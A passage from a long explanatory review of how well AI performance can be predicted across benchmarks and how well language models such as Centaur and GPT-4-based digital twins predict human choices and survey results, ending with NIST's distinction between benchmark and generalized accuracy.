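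They rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks and ran 15 language models on them, from OpenAI's old Babbage model to its o1. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A question's other demands could distort this measure, so the success rate at level 3, for example, includes only questions whose other demands are no higher than 3.

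One can compare a model's ability profile with a question's demands. In the paper's toy example, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the second demand exceeds the second ability. Unlike difficulty estimates from a leaderboard, the profile doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

For the actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that turns the 19 ratings into a probability of success. They compared it with two assessors that use the question's text. One was a random forest fed with word embeddings, which are numerical summaries of word meanings, and the other was a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The averages over the 15 models, which give more weight to the more accurate ones, were:

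| | Random split | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Calibration error, demand ratings | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Calibration error, fine-tuned Llama | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

On a random split of the questions, the demand ratings and the fine-tuned Llama order questions equally well. The ratings do better only as the new questions become less like the old ones, so a comparison on a random split alone would miss their advantage. The difference in training time might still be reason enough to choose the ratings, since a predictor that uses them trains in 4 seconds on a laptop, while Llama takes 300 hours on a graphics processor.

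The embedding assessor did worse than guessing on withheld benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o. The test's design may be partly responsible. Withholding a hard benchmark leaves easier questions in the training data, so an assessor that has learned little except the average success rate will predict the highest success rate on the hardest benchmark. If the AUROC pools questions from all the withheld benchmarks, these predictions lower it by ranking hard questions above easy ones.

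The average of 0.75 also hides a difference between kinds of model:

| | Questions answered correctly | AUROC, random split | AUROC, withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B (reasoning) | 56% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

From the random split to the withheld benchmarks, the assessors' scores fell by an average of 0.13 for the six reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and by 0.05 for the other nine models. The ranking of the assessors also changed with the questions, as o1 was easier to predict than the small Llama model on the random split but harder on the withheld benchmarks.

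These losses may arise because the relation between the rated demands and a reasoning model's success differs from one benchmark to another. For instance, reasoning training may help much more with some kinds of question than the ratings imply. This seems more likely than Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that the questions are too easy to show where strong models fail. Their suggestion could explain the result for o1, which got only 16% of the questions wrong, but not the result for the distilled Qwen 7B model, which got 44% wrong and still lost 0.14. GPT-4o got 29% wrong and lost 0.06.

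Calibration held up better, with an error of about 4 percentage points on withheld benchmarks. This is encouraging for estimating an average over many questions. But an assessor can be too optimistic about one benchmark and too pessimistic about another and still look well calibrated on the two combined.

Zhou and colleagues claim "high predictive power" on new tasks and benchmarks, and acknowledge that their ratings cover only text and that their battery contains few very hard questions. They expect that a battery with better coverage of the possible combinations of demands would raise accuracy on new benchmarks to the level of the random split, but they call this a hypothesis. The models are also old by now.

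### Abilities across three maths tests

A similar approach gives higher figures in mathematics. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) labelled questions from three maths benchmarks with the abilities each question needs, using a list of 35, and estimated how strong 41 models were in those abilities. Their method predicted success on unseen questions with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks, a drop of only about 0.03.

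They also estimated each ability using one benchmark at a time and compared the results. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.66. Of the 19 abilities with enough questions in all three benchmarks, 14 had correlations above 0.5 for every pair. This is good evidence that something about the models carries over from one benchmark to another.

The correlation is weaker evidence that the separate abilities carry over. The 41 models include weak and strong ones, and a model that is better at everything will have higher estimates for both algebra and geometry on any test. One general skill could therefore produce most of the correlation. It could also raise the AUROC if that was calculated across all the models together, because part of the task would then be to tell strong models from weak ones. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by calculating the AUROC separately for each model. Their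 withheld benchmarks also came from different subjects, while Zhang and colleagues predicted maths results from other maths results.

### Which model will struggle in which language

A direct way to measure interaction is to give many models the same questions in many languages. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) did this with school arithmetic in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, which native speakers translated into 15 languages with help from AI models. Twenty versions of each template gave 2,000 questions per language. The team chose languages from different language families, with different amounts of text on the web, and open-weight models that covered a wide range of sizes within each model family. They say they weren't looking for the best performers.

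Every language has the same problems, so differences between languages can't come from the arithmetic. Enevoldsen and colleagues tried to explain these differences with a few features of each language, mainly how many web pages exist in it and how much its grammar differs from English. They started with a statistical model that used only the size of each AI model, then added the language features and measured how much of the remaining variance they explained.

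The features accounted for 92% of the variance in how hard languages are for models in general, but only 23% of the variance from particular models doing unusually well or badly in particular languages (the model-by-language variance). So a developer can tell from a few public facts that Marathi will be harder than German, but not which of two similar models will have more trouble with Marathi.

Some of the interaction follows a pattern. Larger models lose less in languages with little web text, and so do models that reason before answering. A model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion in English. Most of the remaining 77% seems specific to individual models, though some of it may be noise, since 100 templates are a small sample.

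Enevoldsen and colleagues tested their predictions by withholding one language at a time. They predicted the withheld language's average score to within 3.2 percentage points, and a single model's score in that language to within 6.0. Running ten templates in the withheld language reduced those errors to 2.4 and 4.2 points.

Predicted and actual scores for single models had a correlation of 0.96, which is high partly because the models vary so widely, as with the reward models on RewardBench 2. Even so, the model Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, where its size and the language's features implied 75%. Answers in the wrong format counted as wrong, so the low score may not be a good measure of its arithmetic, but the prediction would still have misled a user who relied on it.

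The templates can also be used to test whether models do better on familiar questions. Models scored an average of 3.1 points lower on the new versions than on the original published problems. The size of the drop was unrelated to a model's accuracy, so it would leave rankings mostly unchanged.

Enevoldsen and colleagues caution that these gaps may have different causes outside school arithmetic. Also, none of their models use the "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network handles each word. Many newer models do.

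### Estimating a full score from a few questions

A developer who wants a new model's score on an existing benchmark can save money by running only some of the questions and estimating the full score. This is known as benchmark prediction or efficient benchmarking. The developer first uses the full results of some older models, called source models, to choose a small set of questions. The developer then runs the new model on those questions and applies a formula, usually also fitted to the source models, that turns the answers into the estimate.

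*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) compares many methods for predicting a model's full benchmark score from a subset of the questions. The paper's own method, mRMR++, picks questions whose results track the full score without duplicating one another, then fits a regression on single questions and pairs of questions. In most of the tests, the source models, whose full results are already known, cover the whole range of scores, so the new models resemble them. With 30 source models and a tenth of the questions from benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, mRMR++ had a typical error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the plain average on a random tenth.

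They then fitted every method on models from the weaker half of the leaderboard and tested it on the top 30%:

| | Typical error, similar models | Typical error, stronger models | Pairs ranked wrongly, similar models | Pairs ranked wrongly, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8% | 24% |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 11.7 | 13% | 16% |
| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 4.3 | 10% | 13% |
| Random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |
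| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 12% | 12% |

(The typical error is the root-mean-square error in points. The shares of wrongly ranked pairs follow from the published rank correlations. Anchor Points picks questions that represent clusters of similar ones, and gp-IRT estimates the new model's ability and each question's difficulty.)

The method that was most accurate on similar models made errors six times as large on stronger ones. Of all the methods tested, only AIPW did better than a random sample, and the difference was within the margin of error. mRMR++ still had an error of 8.6 points when it was fitted on the bottom 70% of models, which left no gap between the source models and the test group.

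One reason is that the chosen questions become too easy. mRMR++ tends to choose questions that about half the source models pass, since those separate the source models best. If two new models would score 75% and 90% on the full benchmark but both pass every chosen question, the formula gives them the same estimate. It also tends to pull that estimate down towards the source models' scores, and Bowyer and colleagues note that their method underestimates the best models even in the ordinary test. They advise against using such question sets on models much better or worse than the source models, and recommend them for uses such as tracking one model during training.

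Predictions lose much less accuracy when a new model comes from a new developer than when it is more capable than the source models. When Bowyer and colleagues withheld a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, the error of mRMR++ rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points. The source models therefore need to be about as capable as the new one but can come from other companies.

### Why random sampling and AIPW survive

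A random sample works on stronger models because it uses nothing learned from weaker ones. If a model would get a share $p$ of all $N$ questions right, its average on $n$ random questions is correct on average, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}.$$

For a model with a true score of 80% on 1,000 questions, testing on a random 100 of them gives a standard error of 3.8 points. This error doesn't depend on how other models score, and it shrinks a little as the model's own true score approaches 100%.

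AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) also starts from a random sample, and uses the source models only to correct for luck in the draw. Bowyer and colleagues credit the method to Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, who proposed it for exactly this situation in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025). It has three steps:

1. Run the new model on the random sample.
2. Fit a regression on the sampled questions that predicts the new model's result on a question from the source models' results on the same question.
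3. Use the regression to predict the new model's average on the sample and on the whole benchmark, and add the difference to its actual score on the sample.

Bowyer and colleagues' formula simplifies to

$$\text{estimate} = \text{score on sample} + (\text{predicted average, all questions} - \text{predicted average, sample}).$$

Suppose the new model gets 80% on the sample, and the regression predicts 78% for the sample and 74% for the whole benchmark. The sample appears to be 4 points easier than the benchmark, so we subtract 4 points from 80% and estimate 76%. If the regression underrates the new model by 10 points on both, it predicts 68% and 64%. The gap is still 4 points, so the estimate is still 76%. If the weak models' results don't help predict the strong model's, the regression gives about the same prediction for every question. The correction is then close to zero, and the estimate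 is roughly the plain sample average. Correcting an AI judge with a small set of expert labels works the same way.

That safety limits the gain: AIPW was as accurate as a random sample with roughly 37% more questions on similar models, but only about 14% more on stronger ones. mRMR++ saves far more questions when its assumption holds, but no one can tell from its answers alone that the assumption has failed. A developer who doesn't know how good a new model is should probably draw questions at random.

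### Correlations across benchmarks

The strongest evidence for stability comes from whole benchmark scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks from developers' announcements and public leaderboards. These scores cover 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least 8 models.

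Two numbers per model summarize most of the table. The first is general capability. All 133 benchmarks depend on it in the same direction, so a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at everything. The second separates subjects, with coding and long documents at one end and competition maths and web research at the other. On sets of benchmarks with a score for every included model, the two numbers explained over 90% of the variation. But some of those sets are tiny. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five such numbers would always explain all the variation among six models.

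Zeng and Papailiopoulos's prediction method, BenchPress, is the additive model plus a correction for the interaction, based on two numbers per model. When they hid half of each model's scores, the method predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. When predictions replaced the hidden scores, 92% of pairs of models at least five points apart on a benchmark stayed in the right order. This strongly supports the trait view of accuracy, at least for models and benchmarks like those in the table.

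Zeng and Papailiopoulos find that a model's scores on five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) are enough to predict its scores on the others to within 3.9 points. But they chose the five using the same table of scores they tested them on, and they say the result isn't an estimate of the error on new data.

They ran a stricter test on 27 models, predicting each model's scores using only models released before it and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But they count each known score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 30 scores, ten of them known, the reported median is therefore the lower quartile of the errors on the other 20. With five known, it is about the 40th percentile of the errors on the other 25. Knowing more of a model's scores surely helps,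 but part of the improvement from 9.2 to 2.6 comes from this way of counting.

The test set also has a selection problem, because researchers can check predictions only against published scores. Developers choose which results to publish, and a model may do worse than expected on benchmarks its developer left out. Nobody knows how accurate the predictions are for the 77% of the table that has no scores, which is the part a user would want predicted.

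Zeng and Papailiopoulos found larger errors for models with few known scores, for models without a close match among the others, and when the training data contained only the oldest models. Removing other models from the same company made no clear difference, which agrees with Bowyer and colleagues' test on model families. They also report that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found predictions reliable only for models that perform similarly to those used for fitting. The conditions linked to larger errors can be checked in advance. Using an error estimate based partly on them, Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected a fifth of the predictions, which had a median error of 1.8 points.

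GPT-5.5 also predicted the hidden scores from the scores of similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it saw the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when it didn't. Some of its accuracy may come from remembering published results, which is also a problem in backtests of forecasters.

A median error of 4.6 points is about what one would get from running the model on a random sample of 34 benchmark questions if its true score is 80%, or 54 if it is 50%. For a multiple-choice test, running those questions costs almost nothing and requires no assumptions about other models. For a benchmark where each task takes an agent several hours, predicting the score could save a lot of time and money. The predictions have more very large errors than a random sample would, so they are better suited to deciding which benchmarks to run than to replacing a real run when the result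 matters.

None of these papers tests a new model on questions that no model has answered. Zhou and colleagues' method would require running the new model on their battery and training an assessor for it, so the model would no longer be new. The assessor would then show the same drop on unfamiliar benchmarks, to an AUROC of about 0.70 for reasoning models, and most of the recent models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table are reasoning models. If the new questions have checkable answers, running the model on a random hundred of them would be safer.

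## AI models that predict people's choices and survey answers

The methods that predict whether an AI system will solve a task can also predict what people will do. Psychologists and market researchers have an obvious use for this, because running a language model is much cheaper than recruiting hundreds of participants. A model trained on past experiments may have to cope with different amounts of change:

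- New participants in a known experiment. The model has already seen how many other people behaved in the same task, so it can do well by predicting what people typically do there.
- A known experiment reworded. People probably behave much as before, but the model has to recognize the task behind the new words.
- A new kind of experiment. The model has no record of typical behaviour in the task and has to work it out from what people do elsewhere.

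### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present Centaur, a language model that they say can predict human behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". They built it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. In a typical transcript, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice wins. The training penalized the model only for errors in predicting participants' choices.

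Binz and colleagues picked the experiments. Most are about learning and decision-making, none depend on anything that text can't convey, and the participants are mainly from Western, educated, rich countries, as the team acknowledges.

They measured fit by the average negative log-likelihood,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gave to the choice that the person then made. Lower is better. Tossing a coin between two options scores ln 2, or 0.69. A score of 0.44 means that the model typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%.

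| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

(Cognitive models are formulas that psychologists have developed for particular tasks. The rows aren't comparable with one another, because the number of possible responses differs.)

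For the first row, Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants, and Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. The new cover story replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets but left the task otherwise unchanged. The new structure was a slot-machine task with three options. Psych-101 includes similar tasks with two options and with more than three, so this tested interpolation between familiar cases more than extrapolation beyond them. The cognitive model is also a weak baseline there, since random guessing among three options scores 1.10. For the new domain, the team tested Centaur on people's answers to law-school admission questions, having deliberately excluded all logical reasoning from the training data.

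Llama trained on Psych-101 did better than plain Llama in every row, by 0.14 for new participants and by 0.12, 0.20 and 0.27 in the three less familiar tests. Binz and colleagues report similar results for six more kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. This is good evidence that some of what the model learned in training carried over to new tasks, though the developers chose them.

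In a test based on economic games, Centaur predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and artificial players 35%. People in the original study also found the artificial players harder to predict. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes Centaur as up to 64% accurate across a series of experiments, but that figure apparently comes from this one test.

### Did Centaur learn the tasks or people's habits?

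In all four tests in the table, Centaur could see what the participant had already done in that session. This helps a lot, because people repeat themselves. Suppose someone chooses slot machine B on 80% of trials. A program that knows nothing about slot machines and gives B a probability of 80% every time will score

$$-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.50,$$

which is about three quarters of the way from a coin toss to a score of 0.44.

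Xie and Zhu (2025) argued in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur relies heavily on this kind of regularity. In four experiments, Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the transcript was cut down to the participant's past choices. Liu and Ding (2025) also used four experiments in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, removing the task instructions in one condition and substituting misleading ones in another. They too concluded that Centaur exploits statistical patterns without understanding the task.

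Removing the instructions is a weaker test than Xie and Zhu's. If a transcript records that someone saw card 3, pressed L and was told that the weather was indeed fine, a reader can work out the task without any instructions. Xie and Zhu's test uses a list of key presses, which reveals almost nothing about the task.

But with only four experiments, the result may depend on which ones were chosen. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran similar tests on about 30 experiments. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, then replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders, keeping the participants' choices and the format of the transcripts. With these changes, the models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training and did worse than chance.

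If past choices had been enough, hiding everything else would have made little difference, so these models did use the content of the tasks, at least across the wider set of experiments. The 75.7% may overstate how much they used it, because the models scored below chance. A model that only lacks information should score at chance, so the lower scores suggest that the strange-looking text also misled them. Oh and Gobet tested their own models, the largest of which has a fifth of Centaur's parameters, so Centaur might behave differently.

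*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the closest Centaur's developers have come to a reply. It introduces Psych-201, a larger collection with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. On Psych-201 experiments absent from its training data, Centaur improved on its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This tests new people and new experiments together, on many more tasks than the 2025 paper did. It doesn't settle the argument about shortcuts, because a model that had learned only how often people repeat their earlier responses would probably also improve on new tasks.

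A model can rely on habits to predict a customer's eleventh purchase from the first ten, but a researcher who wants to predict an experiment's outcome before running it has no past choices to give the model. In 2025, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur without a person's past choices by feeding it its own choices instead. In one slot-machine task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the 52.8 that people earned. But they ran only three such simulations, and at least two used tasks from the training data.

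### New people are easier than new experiments

Oh and Gobet's models also give a direct comparison of new participants with new experiments. Their main results cover eight models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, again scored by negative log-likelihood:

| | New participants, known experiments | 18 new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Eight trained models, best to worst | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
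| Best model without the training | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Trained models that beat it | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Oh and Gobet found that model size hardly affected accuracy on new participants. When they let training adjust more parameters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their own copy of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. But the larger models did much better on new experiments, so the smallest model would have been a poor choice for those, despite its similar accuracy on new participants.

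The last row is weaker evidence against specialized training than it appears, because it compares trained models as small as 0.135 billion parameters with a general model of 14 billion. Training may have improved most of the trained models even though they still did worse than the larger one. Even so, a small amount of specialized training was enough to beat a much larger general model on familiar experiments, but usually not on unfamiliar ones. Oh and Gobet advise trusting such models for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101 and call the models "unvalidated beyond them".

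### Predicting the results of survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show some respondents a message, show others a different message or none, and compare the two groups' average answers. The difference is the treatment effect. Predicting it doesn't require predicting any individual's answer.

The best-known study of this kind is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which began as a 2024 working paper. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. All 70 had nationally representative American samples. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, so the archive isn't limited to experiments that turned out well. The team asked GPT-4 to answer as a range of Americans would, and calculated each effect from the simulated answers.

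GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 can't have read about, so memory can't be the main explanation for its accuracy. Few of the backtests of AI forecasters could rule out memory in this way.

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) also reports a high correlation between predicted and actual results, in a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another. Hewitt and colleagues' public demonstration site uses GPT-4o-mini to save money, although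 their 0.85 correlation was for GPT-4.

### Right order, wrong size

Doubling every prediction doesn't change the correlation between the predictions and the actual results. Suppose three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts shifts of 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the predictions are too high by 2 points on average.

GPT-4 made roughly this error, overestimating the effects by about a factor of two, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz on the version published in *Nature* in July 2026. Human forecasters overestimated them in the same way. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), which repeated published scenario experiments with language models in place of people, found effects two to three times as large as the originals. The models also produced statistically significant effects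 in 68–83% of cases where the human study had found none.

The predicted order of several messages' effects is enough to choose which to test, but planning the test requires an accurate estimate of the effect's size, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A researcher who believes the effect is twice its true size will recruit a quarter of the people required, and a test planned to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect will have about a 29% chance.

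Halving every prediction would fix this if the factor of two also held for new experiments, but the factor could depend on the topic, the country or the model.

### What later studies found

According to taz, GPT-4 became much less accurate when the team tested it on 15 large studies involving field experiments, which measure what people do outside a survey. The drop could be due to the different outcomes. It could also be due to the fact that large studies often compare many versions of one intervention, because telling similar interventions apart is harder than telling a strong effect in one study from a weak effect in another.

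Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, also tested predictions of field experiments. GPT-4 chose among possible outcomes for 319 published experiments and was right about 78% of the time, according to *Simulating Public Opinion*, a paper that compares language models with simpler statistical methods. GPT-4 was less accurate on studies about gender or outside the West. Because the experiments were published, it may have memorized some of the results in training.

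Newer general-purpose models aren't necessarily better at predicting people's responses. Binz and colleagues (2026) found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, get better at it with each generation. But the further training that turns a base model into an assistant makes it worse at this, and the loss is growing. In the Qwen family, the loss was 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. These losses are small, but most researchers who simulate people use the assistant versions.

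Training on past experiments seems to help models predict the results of new ones. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. Training brought a model's predictions for studies that were not in its training data 36% closer to the distribution of human answers.

It is getting harder to test models on results they haven't already seen. Hewitt has noted that newer models can access fresh online data, so researchers may need archives of unpublished studies to test them, according to Technology Networks' *AI Offers New Ways To Simulate Human Subjects in Social Science Research*.

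### Predicting one person

A digital twin is a language model that is given a lot of information about a particular person and told to answer as that person would. Companies sell twins as a substitute for surveys. In an early test, the twins in a public dataset called Twin-2K-500 had a reported accuracy of 72%. People who answered the questions again later repeated their own answers with about 82% accuracy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins a relative accuracy of 88%.

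*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested the same twins on new questions. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to over 500 earlier questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely participants were to share an article or apply for a job. The 23 co-authors proposed the studies from their own fields and preregistered them.

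They scored each answer by its distance from the person's real answer, as a share of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, answering 6 when the person answered 5 gives an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers to each question, then averaged over questions:

| | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full twin (over 500 answers) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
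| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins are 75% accurate, compared with 63% for random answers. They close about 32% of the gap between random and perfect answers, while GPT-4.1 closes 28% without any information about the person. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. It raised the correlation to 0.197, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

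Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset. The highest correlation was 0.232, from the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Centaur's advantage in psychological experiments didn't carry over to survey questions like these, and twins built from it did worse than the GPT twins. Peng and colleagues suggest that its older base model or the unfamiliar format might be the reason.

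### Why averages and individuals come apart

Suppose five people answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. One predictor says 4 for everybody, and another says 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7:

| | Predicted average (true average 4) | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 4 for everybody | 4 | 0.80 | none |
| One point too high for everybody | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |

The predictor that predicts 4 for everybody gets the average exactly right but doesn't distinguish between people, while the other ranks all five people correctly but gets the average wrong. Their accuracy is almost the same, so a user couldn't tell from accuracy alone which one to use for an election poll and which for picking out likely customers.

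In a treatment effect, even a constant error cancels. A model that puts everybody one point too high, with and without the message, still predicts the right difference. This helps explain how GPT-4 could do so well on survey experiments while GPT-4.1's twins were poor at average answers as well as individual ones. On a typical outcome, the twins' average was 0.35 standard deviations away from the human average. If answers vary normally, asking about five real people would give an average error of the same size. (Peng and colleagues put it at ten people, but they squared the average error, which understates the average squared error.)

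The way researchers calculate a correlation can also make twins look more accurate. Peng and colleagues note that an earlier study of twins, based on two-hour interviews, reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. In the additive model, this correlation is higher when a twin reproduces the question effects. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that honesty matters than that taxes should rise, so a twin whose answers reflect only such differences will correlate well with almost anyone. Calculating the correlation across people for a single question removes that advantage.

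Studies with newer models and other people are consistent with the twin results. *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula, describes a September 2026 study in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 social media posts. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, but always predicting the most common reaction would have been right 79.3% of the time. When asked only whether a person would like or dislike a post, the best models did better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of about 65.5% (always giving the same answer scores 50%). Giving the models more detailed profiles of the participants made almost no difference.

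Binz and colleagues (2026) likewise found almost no benefit from telling models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar facts. The change ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. The models could also see the participant's earlier choices in the experiment, which may be why these facts added so little.

### Which people the models predict less well

Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. They suspect that the text used to train language models overrepresents some groups.

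Twins may be more accurate for moderates simply because they tend to stay near a typical answer. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that always answers 4 has an accuracy of at least 0.83 for anyone who answers 3, 4 or 5, and 0.50 for anyone who answers 1 or 7. People with strong views would therefore get worse twins even if the training text represented every group fairly. This would explain the gaps by education and income only if poorer or less educated people also gave more extreme answers. Comparing people from different groups who gave equally extreme answers could test this.

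The correlation between twins and people was lower on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. On questions with correct answers, twins often answered perfectly, which makes them a poor guide to what most customers know about hidden fees, for example. A classic experiment on people's tendency to stay with a default option is probably in the training data, and the twins reproduced its result. They did not reproduce the result of a new experiment on the same effect.

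## What evaluation reports should say about their scope

Many of the mistakes above happened when somebody applied a correct figure to questions, agents or people outside the test. Developers could prevent some of them by stating what each figure is meant to cover. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued two relevant documents on testing AI models. Medical researchers have had the same problem for longer and have a reporting standard for it.

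### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The more technical of the two documents is NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026). It formally distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions of a test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all questions similar to them. The best estimate is often the same percentage for both, but the margins of error differ.

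Suppose a model always answers 50 of a test's 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 50. Its accuracy on those 100 questions is exactly 50%, however often the developer repeats the test. But if the questions are a random sample from a large pool, another sample of 100 might have contained 44 or 57 that the model can answer. As an estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole pool, 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%.

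A second model might also score 50% because it has an even chance on every question. Its score changes from run to run, and extra runs help. To compare the two models, let $B$ be the variance between questions in a model's chance of success, and $W$ the variance within a question, from one run to the next, averaged over questions. With $n$ questions and $k$ runs of each, the standard errors are

$$\text{benchmark: } \sqrt{\frac{W}{nk}} \qquad \text{generalized: } \sqrt{\frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nk}}.$$

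The first model has $B = 0.25$ and $W = 0$, and the second has $B = 0$ and $W = 0.25$. On 100 questions, their standard errors in percentage points are:

| | Benchmark, 1 run | Benchmark, 25 runs | Generalized, 1 run | Generalized, 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answers | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Even chance on every question | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A single run can't distinguish the two models. Evaluators usually calculate the margin by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by $\sqrt{n}$, which gives about 5 points for both. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, this margin is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

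The choice can also decide whether one model counts as better than another. Suppose each of two models always repeats its own answers, and the first gets 52 of the 100 questions right and the second gets 50. The first is certainly better on this test. But if exactly one model is right on ten of the questions, the first on six and the second on four, the 2-point gap has a standard error of about 3.2 points as an estimate of the gap across the pool, so the second model might easily be the better one there. NIST notes that some pairs of real models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

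### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. Instead of averaging scores, it estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. A simple version is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

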